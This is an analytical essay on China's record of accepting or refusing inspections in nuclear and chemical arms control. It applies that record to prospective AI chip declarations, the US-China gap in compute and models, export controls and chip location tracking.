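In 2004 Hecker learned that General Qian Shaojun's condition for resuming cooperation was a letter from the US government saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The weapons laboratories never resumed their programme. Chinese colleagues told Hecker that the report had humiliated the pioneers of their weapons programme, because the Chinese public believed the accusation.

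China kept or later restored some contacts. Its civilian nuclear institute resumed work with American laboratories, its weapons scientists kept meeting academics from Stanford, and its weapons laboratories were still cooperating with Russia's in 2020. The accusation and the loss of trust explain the break much better than Chinese weakness does, because China was no weaker in 2000 than in 1998.

### Chemical plants

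The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare certain industrial plants and let international inspectors in. China's State Council Information Office says China has declared more industrial facilities and received more inspections than any other member. China has had 701 inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, and was the first member to pass 500 at such sites. It continued this large-scale, verified disclosure while relations with Washington got much worse.

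Wu writes in a Carnegie chapter that during the negotiations on the chemical convention and the nuclear test ban, the United States pressed for on-site inspections and China wanted tighter limits on them. The positions later reversed. The US Senate added constraints on inspections when it approved the chemical convention, and the United States took a negative attitude to inspections in practice, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed them. Wu gives no count of disputed inspections to support this comparison, but the Senate's conditions are solid evidence for the claim about the United States.

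China may have changed its position partly because an unfinished treaty could still turn out to be very intrusive. Once the text is final, a government knows what inspectors may ask to see and can prepare its factories for them.

China also stood to gain from the convention, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the large quantities of chemical weapons its troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. The State Council Information Office says these weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. China complains that Japan still hasn't provided "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" about where they are.

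### Test-ban stations and launch notices

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that detect ground vibrations, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles. According to Medeiros (2001), China and the United States disagreed at the start of the talks in 1994 about on-site inspections and the use of each country's own monitoring technology. China signed in 1996. Five of its seismic and radionuclide stations have gained international certification since December 2016, and an infrasound station in Kunming followed in August 2025. These certifications began 20 years after China signed, so a Chinese signature does not guarantee quick disclosure.

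The Northwest Institute, which turned down the American seismic project, was also mainly responsible for setting up this network in China, according to Prindle. The American project might have exposed tests that China had already carried out, whereas a station records only what happens after it opens, and a country that has stopped testing has little to hide from it. If China did conduct a secret test in 2020, as US officials allege, hosting the stations was less of a concession than it looks, because a small enough explosion can escape detection.

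China gives up even less when it gives notice of missile launches, whether its agreement with Russia requires the notice or it chooses to give one, as it did before its 2024 Pacific test. Satellites can detect these launches anyway, and a warning makes it less likely that anyone will mistake the missile for an attack. The Pacific notice is still a change from 1999, when the *People's Daily* reported the first flight of the DF-31 without naming the missile. Wu calls even that report a rare case of voluntary disclosure.

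### Civilian nuclear sites

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and later accepted some of its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. China accepts these voluntarily, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* records that China went along with stronger safeguards in 1997 but had not endorsed "full-scope" ones, which cover all of a country's nuclear material.

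American help and pressure both mattered, as did the prospect of better access to foreign technology. Hecker reports that by July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at US laboratories, and that China applied the accounting methods first at its two nuclear power plants. Pan explains that China wanted civilian nuclear trade, and the United States made it conditional on better behaviour. In 1996, after news that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets to Pakistan, the United States demanded stricter Chinese export controls before American companies could do nuclear business in China.

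### What separates acceptance from refusal

The table compares these cases with two refusals, the seismic project and the warhead figures.

| Case | Trust | Form | Obligations | Object | Could a rival use the facts to disarm or cut off China? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory visits, 1982–1999 | Fairly high, shaken in 1989 | Bilateral, with the US | Unequal: the US refused a Nevada visit | Military | Hardly | Accepted, then ended |
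| Chemical inspections | Varied | Multilateral | Equal | Mostly civilian | Hardly | Accepted |
| Test-ban stations | Low with the US when certified | Multilateral | Equal | Military | Hardly | Accepted slowly |
| Launch notices to Russia | High | Bilateral | Equal | Military and civilian | No | Accepted |
| Pacific launch notice, 2024 | Low with the US | China's own choice | None | Military | No | Accepted |
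| Civilian nuclear safeguards | Varied | Multilateral | Lighter for China than for most | Civilian | Hardly | Accepted in part |
| Joint seismic project, 1996 | Fairly high | Bilateral, with the US | Equal | Past military tests | Hardly | Refused |
| Warhead numbers and locations | Varied | Any | Any | Military | Yes | Refused |

The last feature, whether a rival could use the facts to disarm or cut off China, separates the cases best. China refused the disclosure with the greatest danger of this kind and accepted nearly all the others. The exception is the seismic project, which China did not accept even though knowing the yields of old tests would not help anyone destroy its missiles. This reasoning could be circular, because it is easy to call a fact harmless once China has released it. That objection does not apply to warhead locations, since anyone could have said in advance that they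 were dangerous to reveal.

Trust helps explain when the laboratory visits ended, but not which arrangements China accepted and which it refused. China refused the seismic project when relations between the laboratories were good, and it gave notice of the Pacific launch when relations with Washington were bad. Trust may matter more for how long a bilateral arrangement lasts. The American laboratory programme collapsed after one public accusation, while cooperation with Russia continued. The multilateral arrangements also survived, probably because leaving them would have antagonised many countries at once.

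Equal obligations matter less to China than its statements suggest. China let Americans into its Lop Nur test site years before it asked to see the Nevada test site, and it continued the exchanges after the Department of Energy refused. The effect of a site being civilian rather than military is harder to judge. China accepted inspection at civilian sites, but those sites also held little information that a rival could use against it, so either fact could explain why it agreed.

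Eight cases are too few to show which of the five features matters most. They also aren't independent, because China agreed to most of them in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was opening up to the world. Today's chemical inspections follow from a promise it made then. More recent signs are mixed. China made a new choice to give notice of a launch in 2024, but Hecker found that after 2013 Beijing severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese experts who attended his seminars. The list also leaves out most of the requests China turned down in private. The list is good evidence that China can accept intrusive inspection, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do so now.

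### What each feature predicts for AI

If China's main concern is being disarmed or cut off, it will resist disclosing where its chips are, who supplied them and which companies depend on foreign sources. It will be more willing to describe safety procedures or report accidents through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. Its resistance to disclosing chips should weaken if the United States relaxes its export controls, even if China is still behind.

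If China's willingness to disclose depends instead on trust, every kind of disclosure would become easier after a good summit and harder after a bad one. If the United States publicly accused China of using AI talks to steal secrets, even harmless exchanges could stop, and they might not resume without an apology.

If the form of the arrangement matters, China will prefer reporting to an international body over reporting to Washington, and will keep reporting when relations between the two governments worsen. The chemical negotiations suggest it would argue for narrow inspection rights while the rules were being negotiated, then comply with what it signed. A tough Chinese position early in AI negotiations would therefore be weak evidence of how China would behave later.

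If China accepts inspection only when obligations are equal, it will refuse inspectors unless they can also visit American data centres and AI companies. The laboratory visits suggest that it might drop this demand if it badly wanted something else from the exchange, such as technical cooperation. If China's decision depends mainly on whether the thing inspected is civilian or military, it will open commercial data centres and consumer models long before anything its army uses. That distinction would be hard to enforce in AI, because the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes.

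These predictions conflict if every country has to give an international agency an inventory of the chips in its commercial data centres. The inventory would be multilateral, equal and civilian, much like the declarations China already makes about its chemical plants, so three of the features predict that China would accept it. But if the data reached Washington, US officials could use it to work out which supply routes to close, and the danger of being cut off predicts that China would refuse. Refusal looks more likely, since China has never accepted a disclosure that would clearly help a rival do it serious harm.

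## Whether China is the weaker side in AI

China has far less computing power than the United States, somewhat weaker models and more spare electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) also found mixed results when it compared China layer by layer with a group of countries built around the G7. It rated China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and the two sides level in AI models.

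### Computing power

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, not counting the compute Chinese firms rent abroad.

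A rough cross-check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the Chinese total is quite uncertain.

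The gap between the largest sites is wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Beijing has given an official figure for its computing capacity, which it has never done for its warheads. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, or 300 billion billion operations a second. This reveals little about AI, partly because the target counts operations at 32-bit precision, whereas H100-equivalents compare chips at 8 bits (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). A foreign analyst would also need to know how much of the total consists of AI chips, because China has supercomputing centres and hundreds of ordinary data centres too.

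### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce about 880,000 that year and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

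The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. This implies a much lower starting point than Epoch's.

Memory is the main bottleneck for now. A fast AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Others rely on slower memory or on a stockpile of foreign parts that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

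In July 2026, practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai likewise told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that the Huawei chips they use were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. One called them "less than H100". Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware, and they lose engineering time whenever they adapt a model to Chinese chips.

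Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Since then, the Chinese developer Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim.

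Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. At the Shanghai conference, it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s so that they can work like one large computer. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. At Huawei's rated speed, a full Atlas system does as much arithmetic as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

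The difficulty is moving data between so many chips. Inside an Nvidia rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In the Atlas, data travelling between distant chips has to cross several shared links that may be congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. This is easier with mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well the full system performs.

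Graylin and colleagues consider this an expensive but workable way to train models, though much less useful for cutting the cost of running them. Triolo thinks the system could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. Huawei did not plan to deliver the full version until the last quarter of 2026, so the conference could show the design but not how it performs in regular use.

### The best models

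Estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models differ widely, partly because the gap has changed and analysts measure it differently. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

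But two months later, on 8 December, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that no Chinese model was left in the top ten on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, compared with a gap of 4 points in January.

Some of that change comes from the test, because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version that gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks in which a model uses tools. On this version the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. New models therefore explain at least six of the 14 extra points, and the harder test may explain much of the rest. The older test may have overstated the ability of Chinese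 models, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

Epoch AI measures the lag in time and finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Even a lag measured in months depends on the method used to calculate it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the next American one above or below it, or draw smooth lines through both countries' results.

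Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed models since January 2026. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month and 8-point figures could both be right if the frontier has been moving faster this year.

Chinese models are probably several months behind American ones, and the newest results suggest the gap is growing. Their price advantage has also shrunk. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per test task, five times as much as OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

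### Why a large compute gap can produce a small capability gap

A country with a seventh of the compute could be only months behind because a model's abilities depend on both how much compute its developer used and how efficiently the training method used it. Analysts multiply the two to approximate "effective compute". If a better method doubles efficiency, a developer needs half as many operations for the same result.

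*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that methods become about six times as efficient each year. A rival with a third of the leader's compute can therefore match the model the leader trains today once methods are three times as efficient, which takes log 3 / log 6 years, or about seven months. The table shows the delay for other compute gaps and for a slower rate of improvement. It includes the slower rate because a few models, such as Grok 3, used a great deal of compute inefficiently and may have pushed the estimate up.

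| Leader's advantage in training compute | Delay if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Delay if it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7 times | 21 months | 13 months |
| 25 times | 35 months | 22 months |

China's average lag of seven months matches the top row better than its national share of compute would suggest. One reason is that a single training run uses only part of a country's chips, so a Chinese lab can concentrate its chips on one run. Chinese labs also rent better chips abroad, learn from published methods and train models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). These aids may not last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

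Methods may recently have mattered more than the size of training runs. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

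China has enough chips for a run of that size. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents ran at 30 percent of their rated speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 48 days. The run would probably take longer in practice, because developers have had trouble with Ascend chips. But a Chinese lab that knew Anthropic's methods could use them with a cluster far smaller than Colossus 2.

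China would need compute to discover such methods for itself. Researchers test many ideas before a final training run, and AI systems now do some of the research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So better algorithms can help China catch up with an existing American model, but America's larger stock of chips helps it produce the next one sooner.

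### Electricity, adoption and talent

China's clearest advantage is electricity. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House adviser David Edelman says China has more generating capacity, more spare capacity in its grid and more new supply on the way, while American projects wait a long time to connect to the grid. Plentiful power makes it easier to run many inefficient chips, but it can't replace the chips Huawei can't make.

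It is harder to tell which side leads in adoption. China Daily reported that in the 30 days to early October, developers used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash more than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Popularity there doesn't necessarily bring in much money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue figures can leave out AI that factories and hospitals use in their own work, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese policy concentrates on such uses.

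The available figures on talent measure researchers' output. By Stanford's count, reported by Caixin Global, China accounts for 41 percent of top AI papers, but the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sees strength in China's dozens of capable labs, compared with three American champions. The Chinese field may be narrowing, since Graylin and colleagues found far fewer models on display in Shanghai than a year earlier, when they had seen more than 100.

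China is therefore clearly weaker in compute and chips, and its best models are some months behind. It is not weaker in energy, and the evidence on adoption and talent doesn't favour either country overall.

### How much is enough?

China has roughly one-seventh as many warheads and one-seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but the two gaps have different consequences. A country can be far behind in warheads and still have enough, because it only needs to be confident that some would survive an attack and reach their targets.

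There is no agreed level of AI capability that counts as enough. For some uses, a model only has to be good enough for the task. A Chinese factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts loses nothing if an American lab has a more capable model, at least until a competitor starts using that model. In cyber operations, relative capability matters because the side with the better model may find a flaw in the other's software first. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a small lead could grow. A Chinese planner could therefore worry about having half of America's compute for the same reasons they would worry about having a seventh.

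The argument that the weaker side resists disclosure holds for longer in AI than in nuclear strategy, because China could never consider its stock of chips safe.

However, secrecy about quantity helps a weak country less in AI than in nuclear weapons. China is safer when other countries don't know how many missiles it has, but hiding its chip count doesn't make its models any better. Secrecy about chips can still be useful, mostly by helping China keep getting them.

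Beijing may also care less about having the most advanced AI than this reasoning assumes. Chan describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI throughout the economy and are less concerned with building a system that can do any mental work a person can. Kristy Loke, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks Xi, by emphasizing openness, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. If so, Chinese leaders judge sufficiency by whether their models are good, cheap and widely available. They could meet that standard while remaining behind, though their push for chip self-reliance suggests they would not be comfortable with a large compute gap.

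### How Chinese experts describe the gap

Chinese experts rarely give a single verdict. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. His estimate is smaller than any gap in Epoch's data since 2023, the smallest of which is four months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research institute for information technology, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning, tool use and original innovation.

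They are more downbeat about hardware. Yu complained that China's AI chips use different software systems and that the country hasn't made all its computing capacity easy for developers to use. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems. Chinese technology leaders were already playing down expectations in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

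Xi has long acknowledged that China depends on other countries for chips. Loke recalls that in 2018 Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors. In a 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi presented China as a country with AI to share. The two messages are compatible, since a country can export good models while struggling to make the chips that train them.

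Chinese commentators have reasons both to understate and to overstate China's position in AI. They can cite a shortage of compute to argue against export controls. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more compute, because labs that are short of it are more likely to cut corners. Claims of near parity also support the case against the controls, since they suggest that the controls have failed. A company looking for customers or investors also benefits from appearing level with the Americans, while a researcher seeking state money for chips has reason to stress how far behind China is.

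American officials also have an incentive to say China is behind, because it supports the administration's claim that its policies are working. In a clip that Brookings replayed, Bessent called the United States an AI superpower and said China was "trailing substantially".

Still, most of these Chinese accounts agree with the foreign estimates that China is well behind in chips and fairly close in models. Beijing could therefore refuse to declare its chips on the grounds that it is weaker, and this would be consistent with what its own experts say. It would be harder to give the same reason for withholding test results, because a state newspaper has already used them to advertise how close China is.

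## What a declaration of chip holdings would expose

China is much further behind in chips than in models, so if the weaker-side argument applies anywhere in AI, it should apply to chips. The argument also requires that the United States could use a Chinese declaration to harm China, which depends largely on how detailed the declaration is.

| What China declares | What Washington could learn | How it could use the answer |
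|---|---|---|
| A rounded national total | The rough scale of China's computing power | Hardly at all, since outside estimates already give a rough scale |
| Totals for each type of chip | How many chips came from sources it did not approve, and how many Chinese factories make | Tighten controls on a particular chip, or on the memory and tools that go into Chinese ones |
| The owner and main user of each group of chips | Which companies depend on foreign chips, and which work for the army or intelligence services | Refuse licences or impose sanctions |
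| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Which countries and data centres they rely on | Restrict sales to those countries or data centres |
| Addresses | Where the most important sites are | Plan sabotage, or an attack in wartime |

### Subtracting the chips Washington can explain

Suppose China declares that its companies and agencies hold 1,000,000 advanced AI chips. Suppose also that American officials know from licences and sales records that 500,000 entered the country legally, and estimate that Chinese factories made another 300,000.

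1,000,000 − 500,000 − 300,000 = 200,000

That leaves a gap of 200,000 chips to explain. Some may have reached China in breach of US rules. Others may be in rented data centres abroad, if the declaration covers those. Errors in the two American figures may also explain part of the gap. If the import figure could be off by 10 percent and the production figure by 30 percent, the true gap could be from 60,000 to 340,000.

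The import figure is probably the more reliable of the two. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers for use in the United States, so enforcing the limit requires counting both. Chinese buyers are also expected to screen out unauthorised remote users. Washington therefore already knows a good deal about the chips it has allowed into China, and a total declared by China would help it estimate how many others the country has.

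A breakdown by type would make the subtraction much more precise. If Washington has never licensed a particular Nvidia chip for China and Chinese factories cannot make it, there is nothing to subtract, and China would have to explain every chip of that type it declared.

Repeating the declaration would show whether a control had worked. Suppose Washington stops all lawful sales, and a year later China declares 1,150,000 chips, including 400,000 made in its own factories. The remainder has grown from 200,000 to 250,000, so officials would know that about 50,000 chips had arrived by some route they had not closed.

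Congress is already considering measures against each part of the sum. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would cut lawful imports by barring sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also covers remote use of chips abroad.
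- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, which would limit what Chinese factories can produce.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, which would help to account for the unexplained remainder.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed them. President Trump might have no choice but to bargain, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Beijing had already denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

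American lawmakers wrote all three bills without Chinese figures, but such figures would help them decide which bill matters most. If Chinese factories had made 500,000 chips in the example above, no chips would be left unexplained, which would weaken the case for tracking exported chips and strengthen the case for restricting chipmaking machines.

### Factories, military users and addresses

Washington would also learn from a declaration how well China's own chip industry is doing. If China declared how many Ascend chips of each version it had, American analysts could work out how much of Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory had been used and how fast Chinese memory was replacing it. They could then judge whether Washington should put more pressure on memory or on the machines that make processors.

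Military and intelligence users are a harder problem for China. Beijing could declare only civilian chips, but Washington could then subtract that total from its own estimate of all the chips China has. Today that would reveal little, because the American estimate is too rough. It would reveal more if American estimates improved, and Beijing couldn't retract the figure it had declared.

Addresses would matter most in a war or a serious crisis. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the leading projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. A government that takes this threat seriously has a reason to keep its most important sites off any list. Still, a large data centre is much harder to hide than a mobile missile,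 because it fills big buildings, needs heavy power lines and can't be moved. Outside analysts already know the location and rough computing power of Huawei's Horinger site, so an address list would mostly add smaller sites and show which of the known ones matter to the army.

### The rule on data centres abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China. US export rules allowed this for years. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules did require a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's own subsidiary abroad, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)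 explains.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

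A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. At 30 percent of its rated speed, it would need about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad for modest uses, but a data centre now needs a licence to rent them enough newly shipped chips to train a leading model.

The rule also covers data centres that already provided more than the threshold, which have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. It adds together the capacity of sites that work as a linked whole. It also introduces licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

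The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been describing what the United States wants from AI safety talks with China. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that American negotiators would keep China's chip data from the people who write export controls.

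The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average, up from three months now. The rule could therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier, even if each new model were as close to that frontier at release as before.

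This is an anonymous forecast about a complete cut-off, and the rule allows for licences. Delays also have causes other than chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One person told The Business Times that the main American labs' defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

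If China had declared its rented chips in October, Washington would have known which companies depended on them most and in which countries, and could have aimed the rule accordingly. Companies might also have faced legal trouble. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements for remote access. A company could therefore declare an arrangement it believed was lawful, and Washington could later argue that it had been illegal all along.

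But Washington knew enough about offshore computing to restrict it without China's help, and it should now learn from licence applications under the rule which data centres serve which Chinese customers. Foreign data centre operators may therefore disclose this part of China's chip holdings whether or not Beijing agrees.

### How close this comes to a disarming strike

Export controls are the closest thing in AI to a disarming strike, but a nuclear strike destroys existing weapons within an hour or so, while most export controls only affect chips that China has yet to receive. An Nvidia chip already in Hangzhou keeps working after Washington bans its sale. Rented chips are the main exception, because a foreign data centre can cut off a Chinese customer's access to chips that are already running. They are also the part of China's holdings most like a missile whose location the enemy knows.

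China also has time to respond to chip controls, whereas no country could replace a destroyed missile force during an attack. It can buy more Ascend chips, offset weaker chips with more electricity, or train models more efficiently. Zhipu says a new design allows its GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, to match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, better methods have made up for some of the missing compute. These substitutes have limits, particularly while Huawei is short of memory, and the effects of the controls build up as old chips wear out.

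Secrecy is also less useful for chips than for missiles. An attacker that destroys 19 of 20 missiles has failed, since the last one may destroy a city, so doubt about hidden missiles can deter a nuclear attack. Export controls that stop 19 of every 20 chips are a great success, so doubt about hidden chips doesn't deter anyone from tightening them. Washington can act on a guess, and the worst likely result is that it annoys its allies and costs American companies some sales.

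American officials' lack of information may even make the controls broader. The November rule put new licence requirements on five countries because of the risk of diversion. With better information, officials might have restricted only particular buyers. This gives China a possible reason to disclose more, but only if it expects Washington to use the data to narrow its controls. American policy since 2022 gives it little reason to expect that.

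The United States could use a declaration to do China real harm, but the harm would be slow and partial, and it would threaten the country's growth in AI more than its survival. Beijing could accept that risk more easily if it got something valuable in return, but it is hard to imagine what would compensate it for losing its nuclear deterrent.

### Chips that report their location

Washington could also get some of this information from the chips themselves. In the most ambitious method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be further away than light travels in half that time. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and therefore not in Beijing. This method usually narrows the chip's location to a region, not a street address, so it reveals less than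 a full inventory would.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this timing method, backed by physical inspections, as the most robust option. According to the report, the system would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs at a manageable price. The report also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It proposes that a certified third party run the servers.

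The Chip Security Act might not require signals of this kind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose the methods and have up to a year after the bill became law to require them. Rehman objects that periodic inspections are not the same as surprise ones.

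The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since announced that companies renting out its chips outside the United States must adopt software that can track processors for US government audits.

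Beijing made its view of such ideas clear in 2025, in a dispute over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. On 31 July, shortly after Washington said it would let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers.

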